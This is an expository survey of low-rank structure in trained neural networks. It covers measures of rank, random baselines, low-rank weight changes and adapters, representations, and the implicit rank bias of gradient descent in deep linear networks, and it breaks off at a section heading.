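# Low-rank structure in trained neural networks and its link to distribution shift

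## Background: rank, training and distribution shift

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Most of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are in large matrices inside those layers. After training, such a matrix often acts strongly on a few directions of its input and only weakly on the rest, which makes it approximately low-rank. Researchers have claimed that trained networks are low-rank, that training makes them so even when no term in the objective rewards low rank, and that low rank affects how a network handles inputs unlike its training data.

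The argument that connects training to low rank, and low rank to behaviour under distribution shift, draws on work by several groups. Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation of Large Models*, review the evidence that low-rank structure appears in many kinds of network. Razin (2024), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank*, proved for several architectures that gradient-based training tends toward low rank. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, linked low-dimensional weights to behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, whose representations shrink as they pass through the layers while the predictions drift toward a constant. Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization*, apply the whole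 argument to graph neural networks, where they note that nobody had yet confirmed even the low rank. These groups mean different things by "low rank", and whether their results fit together depends a good deal on those meanings.

### A layer and its singular values

A layer takes a vector h, multiplies it by a weight matrix W, adds a fixed vector b (the bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function φ to each entry:

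h′ = φ(Wh + b)

A common choice for φ is ReLU, which replaces negative entries with zero and leaves the others alone. The vector h′ is the layer's representation of the input, and it becomes the input to the next layer. Removing φ and the biases reduces the whole network to a product of matrices, W_L ⋯ W₂W₁, called a deep linear network. A single matrix can compute anything this network can, but training the network differs from training a single matrix, and the network is simple enough to analyse. According to Balzano and colleagues, the mathematical theory of how low rank emerges is so far almost entirely limited to deep linear networks.

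Every matrix W has a set of perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂, … and a matching set of perpendicular output directions u₁, u₂, …, such that W turns each vₖ into σₖuₖ. The factors σₖ, sorted from largest to smallest, are the singular values. If a matrix has singular values 8, 1 and 1, a vector of length 1 along v₁ comes out with length 8, while one along v₂ comes out with length 1. So if training inputs lie along v₁ and new inputs lie along v₂, the new inputs produce a much weaker signal. This is most of the intuition connecting rank to unfamiliar inputs, but low rank alone doesn't weaken the signal. The new inputs must also lie along directions with small singular values.

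### Measures of rank

The exact rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values, so the matrix above has rank 3. This count is nearly useless for trained networks, because even a trace of noise makes every singular value non-zero. Although its rank is 3, the matrix above is close to a rank-1 matrix. The best rank-1 approximation keeps the largest singular value and discards the others, by a classical theorem usually credited to Eckart and Young. Its squared error is the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values, which here is 2 out of a total of 64 + 1 + 1 = 66, or about 3%.

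Researchers therefore use continuous measures of rank. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, wanted a quantity that numerical methods could minimise, which an integer does not allow. They divide each singular value by the sum of them all to get shares pₖ, then take the Shannon entropy of the shares, H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ. The effective rank is the exponential of H. For singular values of 8, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.64, and the effective rank is about 1.9. The effective rank always lies between 1 and the exact rank, and equals the exact rank when all the non-zero singular values are equal.

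Stable rank comes from a different problem: approximating a huge matrix from a small random sample of its rows. In *Sampling from large matrices*, Rudelson and Vershynin (2008) call it "numerical rank" and define it as the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. In the example, it is 66/64, or about 1.03. Stable rank also never exceeds the exact rank, and small perturbations of the matrix barely change it.

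Stable rank is also never larger than effective rank. *ER-LoRA* (2025), a paper on adapting vision models to bad weather, relies on this inequality when it compares the two. Each ratio σₖ/σ₁ is at most 1, so squaring it cannot increase it. The stable rank is the sum of these squared ratios, so it is at most the sum of the ratios themselves, which equals 1/p₁. The entropy is an average of the values −ln pₖ, each at least −ln p₁, so the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy, is at least 1/p₁. In the example, the stable rank is 1.03, 1/p₁ is 1.25 and the effective rank is 1.9.

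Stable rank and effective rank can differ greatly. A matrix with one singular value of 100 and ninety-nine of 1 has a stable rank of about 1.01 and an effective rank of about 20. A matrix with just two non-zero singular values, both equal, scores 2 on both measures. The first matrix therefore has the lower stable rank but the higher effective rank, so a paper could reverse its conclusion about which of two networks is "more low-rank" by switching measures. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) uses effective rank because stable rank can be near one while many directions remain active, and so does not predict how far a matrix can be compressed. Reporting both seems safer, as *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) does on the grounds that stable rank reflects how much one direction dominates and effective rank reflects the spread across the others.

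Another measure counts the directions needed to reach a fixed percentage of the sum of squared singular values. *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes* (2026), which applies the idea outside neural networks, calls any such threshold arbitrary and also uses the entropy measure and stable rank. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) uses "effective rank" for a different formula, the participation ratio, which is computed from squared singular values. Applied to the same small matrix, all of these measures give the following values.

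| Measure | Calculation | Value for 8, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | number of non-zero singular values | 3 |
| Directions needed for 95% of the squared total | one direction gives 97% | 1 |
| Directions needed for 99% of the squared total | two directions give 98.5% | 3 |
| Entropy | −Σ pₖ ln pₖ | 0.64 |
| Effective rank | exponential of the entropy | 1.89 |
| Effective rank of WᵀW | the same formula applied to 64, 1, 1 | 1.17 |
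| Participation ratio | (Σσₖ²)² / Σσₖ⁴ | 1.06 |
| Stable rank | Σσₖ² / σ₁² | 1.03 |

The row for WᵀW matters because many papers measure a matrix of covariances or similarities, whose singular values are the squares of the original ones. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) applies Roy and Vetterli's formula directly to weights, but for representations it subtracts the mean and applies the formula to the covariance matrix. The two numbers have the same name and formula but are on different scales. *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (Huh, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) drops the exponential and reports the entropy itself as "effective rank", so a value of 2 there corresponds to about 7.4 on the original scale. It also computes the entropy on a matrix of cosine similarities between representations, which ignores each representation's length.

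Figures from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even when they have the same label. A trend within a single paper, such as a fall in effective rank over training, is more trustworthy. None of the measures in the table depends on a matrix's overall size. Multiplying a matrix by 0.001 leaves them all unchanged, because rank describes how a matrix divides its stretching among directions.

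### Four things that can be low-rank

The formulas apply to any matrix, which leaves open which matrix to measure. At least four objects go under the description "low-rank network":

- a weight matrix W as it stands after training
- the change in that matrix, meaning its final value minus its starting value
- the representations of a dataset at some layer, stacked into a matrix with one column per input
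- the function that the network computes from input to output

Two lines are enough to show that these come apart:

If a weight matrix starts as the 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix, which has rank 1,000, and training adds a matrix of rank 1, the final weight matrix still has rank at least 999.

In fine-tuning with adapters, engineers freeze a trained matrix and learn only a small low-rank addition to it. Balzano and colleagues note that the resulting matrix is generally not low-rank. *ER-LoRA* therefore measures the frozen weights and the change from fine-tuning separately.

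The rank of a weight matrix can also be higher or lower than the rank of the resulting representations. If every input is a multiple of the same vector, the identity matrix has full rank but gives representations of rank 1. Representations can have a higher rank than the weights only if the network has a nonlinearity, because multiplying by a matrix never raises the rank. For example, let W be the single column (1, −1), which has rank 1, and let the inputs be the numbers 1 and −1. After ReLU, the representations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which together have rank 2. This difference is one reason to be careful about applying results from linear networks to ordinary ones.

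Of the four, the function is the hardest to assign a rank. A deep linear network's function is a matrix, the product of its layers, so its rank is well defined, but a nonlinear network has no such matrix. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and instead study the representations just before the output layer. They claim simplicity only for these representations, not for the function. Razin defines a rank for the whole input-output mapping of certain networks with polynomial nonlinearities, using the tensors (arrays with more than two dimensions) that correspond to these networks.

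This makes the claims less closely connected than they first appear. The most striking plots in Balzano and colleagues' overview show low-rank changes in weights, while Razin's theorems concern the mapping from input to output. Kang and colleagues' explanation for shrinking representations requires that the weight matrices themselves favour a few directions and that training representations lie along them. Evidence about one of these objects may well bear on another, but only with an argument that connects them.

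### Training, bias and shift

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far predictions are from the correct labels. Basic gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Proofs often use gradient flow instead, in which the steps become infinitesimally small and the weights follow a smooth path, dW/dt = −∇L(W), where L is the loss. Kang and colleagues' theoretical results are for gradient flow. Real training takes finite steps on random batches of data, so these results describe an idealised version of it.

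Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every step. For plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the loss. It is therefore an explicit form of regularisation, since someone chose the penalty and its strength. Shrinking a matrix uniformly doesn't change its effective or stable rank, so weight decay can lower rank only together with the gradient, which builds some directions back up and lets others shrink. *Spectral Weight Decay* modifies the decay to target rank directly. In a language model with 257 million parameters, one setting cut the mean effective rank of the weights by a factor of 2.17 but raised validation loss by 1.10%.

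Implicit regularisation is a preference for some solutions over others that arises from the training procedure or the way the model is parameterised, with no penalty in the loss. For example, suppose a regression problem requires only that two weights add up to 2. Infinitely many pairs satisfy this, including (2, 0), (5, −3) and (1, 1), and all have the same loss. Gradient descent from (0, 0) always changes both weights by the same amount, so it ends at (1, 1), the solution with the smallest length. Razin describes the broader hope that networks with far more weights than training examples still predict well on new data for a similar reason, because training finds solutions of low complexity. Theorists have yet to identify the right measure of complexity, and Razin proposes rank as a candidate.

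Simplicity bias is a related tendency of trained networks to rely on few or simple input features when more complex features also predict the label. For example, if every training image of one class is red and round and every image of the other is blue and square, a network may use colour and ignore shape, and its training accuracy will not show this. The "low-rank simplicity bias" in the title of Huh and colleagues' paper instead concerns the dimension of internal representations. A connection between the two is plausible but needs separate evidence, since a low-dimensional representation could still encode a complicated feature.

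Ignored features start to matter under distribution shift, when the inputs in use differ from those in training. Kang and colleagues work with a restricted version called covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes but the rule from input to label, P(y | x), stays fixed. For example, adding noise to a photograph of a car does not change its label. This assumption is convenient but does not always hold. Rotating handwritten digits is a standard way to produce shifted inputs, but rotating a 6 far enough turns it into a 9.

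### One layer of a graph network

A graph neural network takes as input a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, and keeps a representation for every node. Jegelka (2022), in *Theory of Graph Neural Networks*, describes the standard design, called message passing. Each layer first aggregates the representations of a node's neighbours, for instance by summing them into a message m. It then updates the node's own representation h, typically to φ(W₁h + W₂m), with the same two weight matrices for every node. After three layers, a node's representation depends on everything within three edges of it. To make a prediction about the whole graph, a final readout step combines all the nodes, often by a sum or an average. If the node representations are stacked as columns of a matrix H, the layer becomes φ(W₁H + W₂HA), where the matrix A records which nodes are neighbours.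 Because A comes with the input, the rank of the representations depends on the shape of the graph as well as on the learned weights W₁ and W₂. As layers are added, repeated aggregation can push the representations toward rank one, an effect known as rank collapse. *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* (2026) tracks this effect with a distance to the nearest rank-one state. Distribution shift also takes new forms, since the graphs met in use may differ from the training graphs in size or in the number of neighbours per node, even when the attributes of individual nodes resemble those seen in training.

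## Where low rank is found in trained networks

Networks usually start from random weights, and a random matrix already has unequal singular values. Some measures of rank therefore give it a value well below its width even before training. Training produced low rank only if the rank ended below this starting value.

### The random-matrix baseline

Stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one. For an n × n matrix of independent Gaussian entries with variance s², the sum is about n²s², because it equals the sum of the squared entries. Random matrix theory puts the largest singular value near 2s√n, so its square is about 4ns² and the stable rank is about n/4. A random matrix of width 1,000 therefore has a stable rank of about 250, so finding that value in a trained layer is not evidence that training removed three quarters of the directions.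 For an m × n matrix the baseline is mn/(√m + √n)², or about 444 for a 4,000 × 1,000 layer. Effective rank has a much higher baseline, about 0.8n for a square matrix.

The same theory predicts the whole distribution of singular values, called the Marchenko–Pastur law. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compares this law with spectra from three language-model architectures, averaged over all blocks of each model. Query matrices consistently depart from the law more than attention-output matrices do, which suggests that training changed them more. *Diffract* (2026) fits the bulk of each spectrum with the Marchenko–Pastur law and the heavy tail with a power law. This method suits trained matrices that are still mostly random, with some learned structure added.

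This picture strongly affects which measure of rank to trust. Suppose a random 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a largest singular value of 2, and training adds a rank-1 matrix with a singular value of 10. The largest singular value of the sum is about 10.1. The stable rank drops from 250 to about 11, but the effective rank falls only from about 805 to about 793, and the exact rank stays at 1,000.

### Trained weights

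*Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) reports that the attention and feed-forward matrices of two pretrained language models, Phi-2 and GPT-J, generally have small stable ranks, which vary by layer and matrix type. GPT-J is 4,096 wide, and a random square matrix of that width would have a stable rank near 1,024, so a small value is a real departure from the random baseline. But a few dominant directions could produce a small stable rank, as in the example above, so we can't infer from it how many directions the model uses.

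Measurements that cover more of the spectrum give quite different results. In *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, Lee (2026) studied every attention head in five language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. An attention head multiplies the representation x of each position in a text by two matrices, giving a query W_Q x and a key W_K x. The scaled inner product of one position's query with another's key is a logit, which sets how much the first position draws on the second. The two matrices affect the logits only through the product M = W_QᵀW_K.

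In GPT-2, M is a 768 × 768 matrix, but its rank can't exceed 64, the dimension of the queries and keys, so M is low-rank by design. Training could still concentrate M further within those 64 directions. If all 64 singular values were equal, 58 would make up 90% of the squared total. Lee found that the median head in GPT-2 needs 49 to reach 90%. Across the five models, this figure ranges from 38 to 75, out of 64 or 128 available directions. Lee calls these spectra flat, which slightly overstates it, since the larger models need only about 60% of the directions. Still, discarding most of the directions would lose a good deal of M.

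*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) tracks attention weights during training and finds no collapse either. The ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value in the query matrices spikes to between 10⁵ and 10⁶ in some layers during the first 10,000 steps, then settles at low values by step 15,000. A low ratio means the matrix still acts appreciably on every direction. The number of singular values needed to reach 99% of the sum of their squares also stays well above one, but this is weak evidence because it can also be true of a very low-rank matrix.

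A comparison with deliberately low-rank training supports the same conclusion. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 60, 130 and 350 million parameters with ordinary training and with five methods that each impose some low-rank structure. At 350 million parameters, ordinary training produced attention and feed-forward weights with the highest effective rank and stable rank of the six. They ran each method only once per size, so small differences between methods may be noise. The result also doesn't show that ordinarily trained weights match the random baseline in rank.

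In a vision transformer, Balzano and colleagues found pronounced low-rank structure in the projection matrices of the deeper layers but no clear low-rank structure in those of the shallower layers. A measurement at one deep layer is therefore poor evidence about a whole network. In their overview of low-rank structure, they also write that the optimal weights of nonlinear networks are often not inherently low-rank.

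### Weight changes and gradients

The evidence is better for the change from initial to final weights. Balzano and colleagues plot the singular values of this change at the next-to-last layer of four networks. Two of these, a deep linear network and a multilayer perceptron (a plain stack of fully connected layers), were trained on handwritten digits. The other two, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, were trained on small photographs. In all four, gradient descent moves a small portion of the singular values and leaves the others almost unchanged.

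As with the identity matrix earlier, a low-rank change removes little rank from a full-rank starting matrix. In *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks*, Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a three-layer linear network of width 30 to fit a target of rank 3. Each weight matrix started as a scaled orthogonal matrix, whose singular values are all equal. Training changed at most six singular values in each matrix. The other 24 stayed equal to each other and close to their starting value, so the trained matrix still had rank 30.

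How close that matrix is to low-rank depends on the scale of its initialization. If the 24 unchanged singular values are 0.01 and the learned ones are near 1, the matrix is very close to rank 6. If the unchanged ones are also near 1, it isn't low-rank in any useful sense, although the change may look just as striking on a plot. In this linear setting, weight decay removes the dependence on initialization by shrinking toward zero the values that learning would otherwise leave unchanged.

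In *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to nonlinear networks. Their theorem covers a two-layer network W₂φ(W₁X) with K outputs and d input dimensions, where K < d/2. They fix W₂, initialize W₁ as a small multiple of a matrix with orthonormal columns, and train W₁ by gradient descent on squared error. The inputs are whitened (rescaled to vary equally in every direction).

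The gradient for the first layer shows where the low rank comes from:

G = [(W₂ᵀE) ⊙ φ′(W₁X)] Xᵀ

Here E holds the prediction errors, with one row per output, φ′ is the slope of the activation function, and ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry. If the slope were constant, G would be a multiple of W₂ᵀEXᵀ, which has rank at most K because E has only K rows. Small initial weights keep the inputs to φ close to zero, where the slope of a smooth function hardly varies, so the gradient is approximately rank K. This argument does not apply to ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Different examples therefore have different slopes, however small the weights are.

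Training nevertheless changes W₁ mainly in 2K dimensions rather than K. An input direction stays nearly untouched if the gradient barely acts on it and W₁ sends it to an output direction that the gradient barely reaches. Each condition rules out up to K of the d input directions, leaving at least d − 2K that hardly change, or 24 for a network with 32 input dimensions and 4 classes. Xu and colleagues trained six networks of this kind, and the 24 directions moved noticeably less under three smooth activation functions than under ReLU and two of its variants.

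The theorem bounds the change outside the 2K-dimensional part at each step, and the bound loosens as the gradient's main directions drift from where they started. Small changes can add up over many steps, so the evidence about whole training runs is mostly experimental. In experiments that matched the theorem's setting exactly, the 2K-dimensional part accounted for almost all of the change in W₁, averaged over ten runs. The pattern also held in four-layer networks. It held approximately with unwhitened data, cross-entropy loss and other optimisers, though less so with Adam and Muon, which rescale the gradient before each step.

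Xu and colleagues then built networks that could train only within a subspace of this size. To sort clothing images into ten classes, they used a four-layer network with an internal width of 20 instead of 784. Its test accuracy almost exactly tracked that of the full network when they chose the subspace from the first gradient, but training got stuck at a clearly worse solution when they chose it at random. They also put a similarly narrowed classifier on top of a pretrained convolutional network. Accuracy nearly matched the full version when they trained the whole model, but fell short by about 5–10% when they trained only the classifier.

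The theorem requires K < d/2, so it does not apply to language models. These models often have smooth activation functions, but they have an output for every token in their vocabulary, usually tens of thousands, and a width of perhaps a few thousand.

The gradient of a fully connected layer is a sum of one rank-1 matrix per example, so a batch of 128 images cannot produce a gradient with rank above 128. Balzano and colleagues discuss evidence of even lower rank. For example, the paper introducing the AdaRankGrad method found that the rank of each layer's gradient falls toward one as training converges. Another method, GaLore, saves memory by projecting gradients onto a low-rank subspace that it periodically recomputes.

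Low-rank gradients don't imply low-rank weights, because the gradients' subspace changes during training. Four rank-256 updates in different subspaces can add up to a matrix of rank 1,024. Shivagunde and colleagues found something like this when they trained models with GaLore. At 350 million parameters, GaLore restricted updates to rank 256, yet the effective and stable ranks of the trained weights closely tracked those from ordinary training.

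### Low-rank adaptation and truncation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, is the most widely used application of low-rank changes. This adapter method keeps the matrix W frozen and adds to it a product BA of two thin matrices. A 768 × 768 matrix W, as in the language model BERT, has 589,824 entries. At rank 8, B and A together have 12,288, about 2% as many. One of the two starts at zero, so fine-tuning begins exactly from the pretrained model.

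When LoRA works, it shows that some low-rank change is sufficient for the new task. This isn't evidence about the rank of W, which LoRA leaves unchanged, and it is only weak evidence about the change that unrestricted fine-tuning would have made. Deep LoRA, a variant that Balzano and colleagues describe, gives better evidence about the latter. It writes the weight change as a product of three matrices, and its training tends to settle on a lower rank than the maximum allowed. On BERT, ordinary LoRA used all 8 dimensions in every layer, while Deep LoRA used far fewer, with a numerical rank of zero in most layers. Deep LoRA also did better on test data when training examples were scarce. However, LoRA doesn't always match full fine-tuning, which Balzano and colleagues take as a sign that good weights are often not low-rank.

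Truncation, which drops the directions of a trained matrix that have small singular values, tests a different claim. Sharma, Ash and Misra drew attention to it in 2023 with LASER (layer-selective rank reduction). They found that heavily truncating certain matrices, chosen separately for each task, could preserve or even improve a language model's accuracy, and that this worked especially well in the later feed-forward layers. This shows that some directions in some matrices are dispensable for a given task. The result is weak evidence about the typical matrix, because the search picked out the matrices where truncation helped.

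Later work on compressing whole models gives weaker evidence of low rank. *Spectral Weight Decay* truncates the weight matrices of a 500-million-parameter language model while allowing its validation loss to rise by 4%. The model shrank by a factor of only 1.14 when it had been trained with ordinary weight decay, and by 1.89 when it had been trained with a penalty that targets rank. Storing a square matrix of width n as two factors of rank r takes 2rn numbers instead of n², so it saves space only if r is below n/2. Leaving the embeddings and output layer uncompressed also lowered both figures. Even so, 1.14 is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary training leaves most singular values near zero.

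Stable rank gives a lower bound on the loss from truncation. Xu (2026) notes in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* that keeping k directions of a matrix with stable rank ρ loses at least a fraction 1 − k/ρ of the squared total. At the random baseline of 250, keeping 100 directions must lose at least 60%. But a low stable rank does not guarantee that a matrix compresses well. In the earlier example of a random matrix with one large direction added, the stable rank is about 11, but keeping the top 11 directions would lose almost 90% of the squared total. In Xu's measurements on the Qwen3 and Gemma3 model families, a formula based on stable rank and the share of parameters kept predicted accuracy loss well for attention layers under one activation-aware method, with a correlation of 0.89. For plain truncation, the best formula across all layers reached a correlation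 of only 0.28.

Compression methods differ partly in how they account for a layer's inputs. The harm from dropping a singular direction depends on how much the inputs lie along it as well as on its singular value, so the directions with the smallest singular values are not always the safest to drop. The better methods therefore measure how the inputs are distributed and minimise the error in the layer's outputs. When such a truncation succeeds, it may be stronger evidence of low rank in the representations than in the weights.

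### Representations

Representations seem to have stronger low-rank structure than weights, at least in language models. Balzano and colleagues cite earlier work that found this for transformer activations. Lee made a related comparison within single attention heads, using 256-token passages from five books. For each head, Lee computed the matrix of logits between all pairs of positions, subtracted each row's average, and counted the singular directions needed to reach 90% of the sum of squared singular values. The medians over heads are below, beside the counts for the weight product M and for a flat spectrum.

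| Model | Directions available in M | Flat spectrum | Weight product M | Logits on real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 | 58 | 49 | 2 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64 | 58 | 38 | 8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 128 | 116 | 75 | 11 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 128 | 116 | 70 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 128 | 116 | 66 | 10 |

The logits need far fewer directions than the weights that produce them, so the concentration must come largely from the representations that enter the head. Lee conjectures that each passage occupies only a few directions and that different passages occupy different ones, which would also explain why the weights have so many. The measurements fit this conjecture. The 90% threshold is fairly lenient because attention exponentiates the logits, which magnifies small errors. Keeping ten directions still shifted between 15% and 23% of the attention weight to the wrong positions in the median case.

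In image classifiers, the clearest results concern the representations just before the output layer. Balzano and colleagues use singular values to show that the last-layer activations of a residual network gradually became low-rank during training. The network was trained on photographs with 60% dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Huh and colleagues found that the singular values at this layer were similarly concentrated, and more strongly so in deeper networks.

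A phenomenon called neural collapse gives an exact number for this layer. Papyan, Han and Donoho described it in 2020, in classifiers that they kept training after the training error had reached zero. The representations of each class contract toward their class mean, until all the training images of cats, for instance, have almost the same representation. The class means spread out so that every pair is equally far apart.

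Suppose there are ten classes of equal size, with mean representations μ₁ to μ₁₀, and let μ be the average of the ten. The centred means μ₁ − μ, …, μ₁₀ − μ add up to zero, so they span at most nine dimensions. In general, K classes give at most K − 1. Under complete collapse, every representation equals its class mean, so the training set's representations in a 512-unit layer span only nine dimensions once the overall mean is subtracted. The class means are also equally spaced, so the nine nonzero singular values are equal, and the stable rank and effective rank are both exactly nine.

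That is far below any random baseline, but the number of classes determines it. The same 512-unit layer trained on 1,000 classes would have an upper limit of 999 dimensions, which is no restriction. The limit is even further from restricting a language model, which has tens of thousands of possible next tokens. Neural collapse also concerns only the representations of the training set at one layer. The weights of that layer can have any rank consistent with those representations, although a related effect, neural rank collapse, links the clustering of classes to the rank of the weights when training uses weight decay.

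## Why gradient descent favours low rank in linear networks

Training a deep linear network means fitting a product of N matrices to data:

W = W_N ⋯ W₂W₁

Theorists call this fitting problem matrix factorisation, and N is its depth. In the results below, the factors are wide enough for their product to be any matrix of its size. The architecture therefore does not limit the rank, so any low-rank solution must result from the training.

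The usual test problem is matrix completion, which means filling in the hidden entries of a matrix from the visible ones. The visible entries act as training data and the hidden ones as test data. Matrix sensing is a more general version in which each measurement is a weighted sum of the entries. In both problems, infinitely many matrices usually fit the training data perfectly, but most of them give wrong values for the unseen data.

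### The nuclear-norm conjecture

Suppose the unknown matrix is 2 × 2, and the only measurement is that twice the first diagonal entry plus the second equals 20. Gradient descent on the matrix itself, starting from zero, moves the first diagonal entry twice as fast as the second and leaves the other two entries at zero. It ends with 8 and 4 on the diagonal, a rank 2 matrix that has the smallest sum of squared entries of any fit. A diagonal of 10 and 0, with zeros elsewhere, also fits the measurement. This matrix has rank 1 and the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of any fit. Finding the fit of lowest rank is computationally intractable in general, so statisticians often minimise the nuclear norm as a convex substitute.

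Training a matrix as a product of two factors gives a different solution from training the matrix directly. In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) tried to reconstruct 50 × 50 symmetric matrices of rank 2 from 300 random measurements, far fewer than the 1,275 free entries. Gradient descent on the factors recovered the matrices well if it started close to zero and took small steps, even though nothing constrained the rank. The solutions also had nearly the smallest nuclear norm of any matrices that fit the measurements.

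This led to a conjecture about gradient flow that starts from any full-rank matrix multiplied by a small number α and runs until it converges. If the solutions approach a limit that fits the data as α shrinks to zero, the conjecture is that this limit has the smallest nuclear norm of any matrix that fits the data. The formal statement concerns positive semidefinite matrices (symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues), written as W = UUᵀ.

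Gunasekar and colleagues proved the conjecture only for training that takes infinitesimal steps from a multiple of the identity, with measurement matrices that commute (AᵢAⱼ = AⱼAᵢ for every pair). A single measurement satisfies the commuting condition, so the theorem covers the example above, where two-factor training tends to 10 and 0 instead of 8 and 4. The measurements in matrix completion usually don't commute.

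*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) extended the commuting case to every depth. This result suggested that depth makes no difference, but the paper's experiments showed that it does. Factorisations of depth 3 and 4 were much more accurate than those of depth 2 at completing 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 or 10 from few visible entries. In the same experiments, factorisations of every depth ended with a higher nuclear norm but a lower effective rank than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution, and more so at depth 3 than at depth 2.

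When many entries are observed, the matrix that fits them with the lowest nuclear norm also has the lowest rank, so experiments in that setting can't be used to distinguish the two explanations. Results from experiments with few observed entries, where the distinction can be tested, support the rank explanation.

### How singular values grow

Arora and colleagues then derived an equation for each singular value σ of the product:

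dσ/dt = N · σ^(2 − 2/N) · g

Here g is the rate at which the loss would fall if σ increased while its input direction v and output direction u stayed fixed, so g = −uᵀ∇ℓ(W)v, where ℓ is the loss as a function of W.

The case of 1 × 1 matrices shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose all N factors equal w, so σ = w^N. A small change in one factor changes the product by w^(N−1) times as much, so gradient flow moves each factor at the rate w^(N−1)g. Each of the N factors then changes the product at w^(N−1) times that rate, so σ grows at the rate N · w^(2N−2) · g = N · σ^(2−2/N) · g. Small factors slow growth in two ways, since they receive small gradients and their changes have little effect on the product.

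For larger matrices, the derivation assumes that the factors start out balanced, meaning W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} = W_jW_jᵀ for each neighbouring pair. Gradient flow then keeps them balanced. Balanced factors have the same singular values, and the output directions of each line up with the input directions of the next, so each singular value of the product is the Nth power of a singular value of the factors, as in the 1 × 1 case. Factors initialized to the same multiple of the identity are exactly balanced, and small random factors are approximately balanced. The derivation also assumes that the loss is analytic, a smoothness condition that squared error satisfies, but it doesn't require the data to come from a low-rank matrix.

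At depth 1 the equation reduces to dσ/dt = g, so a singular value's growth rate does not depend on its current size, while at depth 2 the rate is proportional to σ. If g is the same for two singular values of 1 and 0.01, the larger grows 100 times as fast at depth 2 and 1,000 times as fast at depth 4. The equation does not describe how the directions u and v turn during training, for which Arora and colleagues derive separate, more complicated equations.

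### An example with two singular values

Suppose the data reveal the whole target matrix, which has singular values 10 and 1. The loss is half the squared error, the depth is 2, and the product starts at 0.001 times the identity. For a singular value with target μ, the pull g is μ − σ, so the growth equation becomes

dσ/dt = 2σ(μ − σ)

This is the logistic equation from population biology. Growth is exponential at first and levels off near μ. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, give its solution from a starting value α:

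σ(t) = αμ / (α + (μ − α)e^(−2μt))

Solving σ = μ/2 for t gives the time at which a singular value reaches half its target, ln((μ − α)/α) / (2μ). This is ln(9,999)/20, or about 0.46, for the target of 10, and ln(999)/2, or about 3.45, for the target of 1.

| Time | First singular value | Second singular value | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.00 |
| 0.46 | 5.0 | 0.003 | 1.00 |
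| 1 | 10.0 | 0.007 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 0.05 | 1.03 |
| 3.45 | 10.0 | 0.5 | 1.21 |
| 6 | 10.0 | 0.99 | 1.35 |

Stopping at time 1 or 2 therefore gives almost exactly the best rank-1 approximation of the target. A single matrix trained on the same loss does not pass through a nearly rank-1 phase. Its singular values follow dσ/dt = μ − σ, so both are halfway to their targets at about time 0.69, and the effective rank never falls below the target's value of 1.36.

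In *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization*, Chou, Gieshoff and colleagues (2021) proved that the same thing happens with finite steps if the step size is below an explicit limit. They assume that the target is fully observed and symmetric, and that every factor starts at the same small multiple of the identity. One of their runs used a 200 × 200 target with non-zero eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1. They measure effective rank as the sum of the singular values divided by the largest, not with the entropy-based measure in the table. The product's effective rank starts at 200, drops to about 1, and then climbs to plateaus near 1.5 and 1.6. Their theorems give the time intervals for these plateaus, which someone who wants a low-rank approximation could use to decide when to stop training. Negative eigenvalues never appear in the product when all the factors start exactly the same, but they do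 if one factor starts slightly smaller than the others.

In all these cases the low rank is temporary, because the data determine every entry and training eventually fits them all. A preference for low rank can survive to the end of training only when the data leave some freedom. The single measurement from earlier, twice the first diagonal entry plus the second equals 20, does leave it. The measurement always pulls twice as hard on the first entry as on the second. Starting from 0.001 times the identity, the growth equation gives these end points:

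| Depth | First entry | Second entry | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 1.89 |
| 2 | 9.95 | 0.10 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 10.00 | 0.007 | 1.01 |

All three solutions fit the measurement perfectly. With two or more factors, the first entry grows fast enough to account for nearly the whole measurement while the second is still tiny. The error is then zero, so the second entry stops growing, which is an example of implicit regularisation.

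### Greedy low-rank learning

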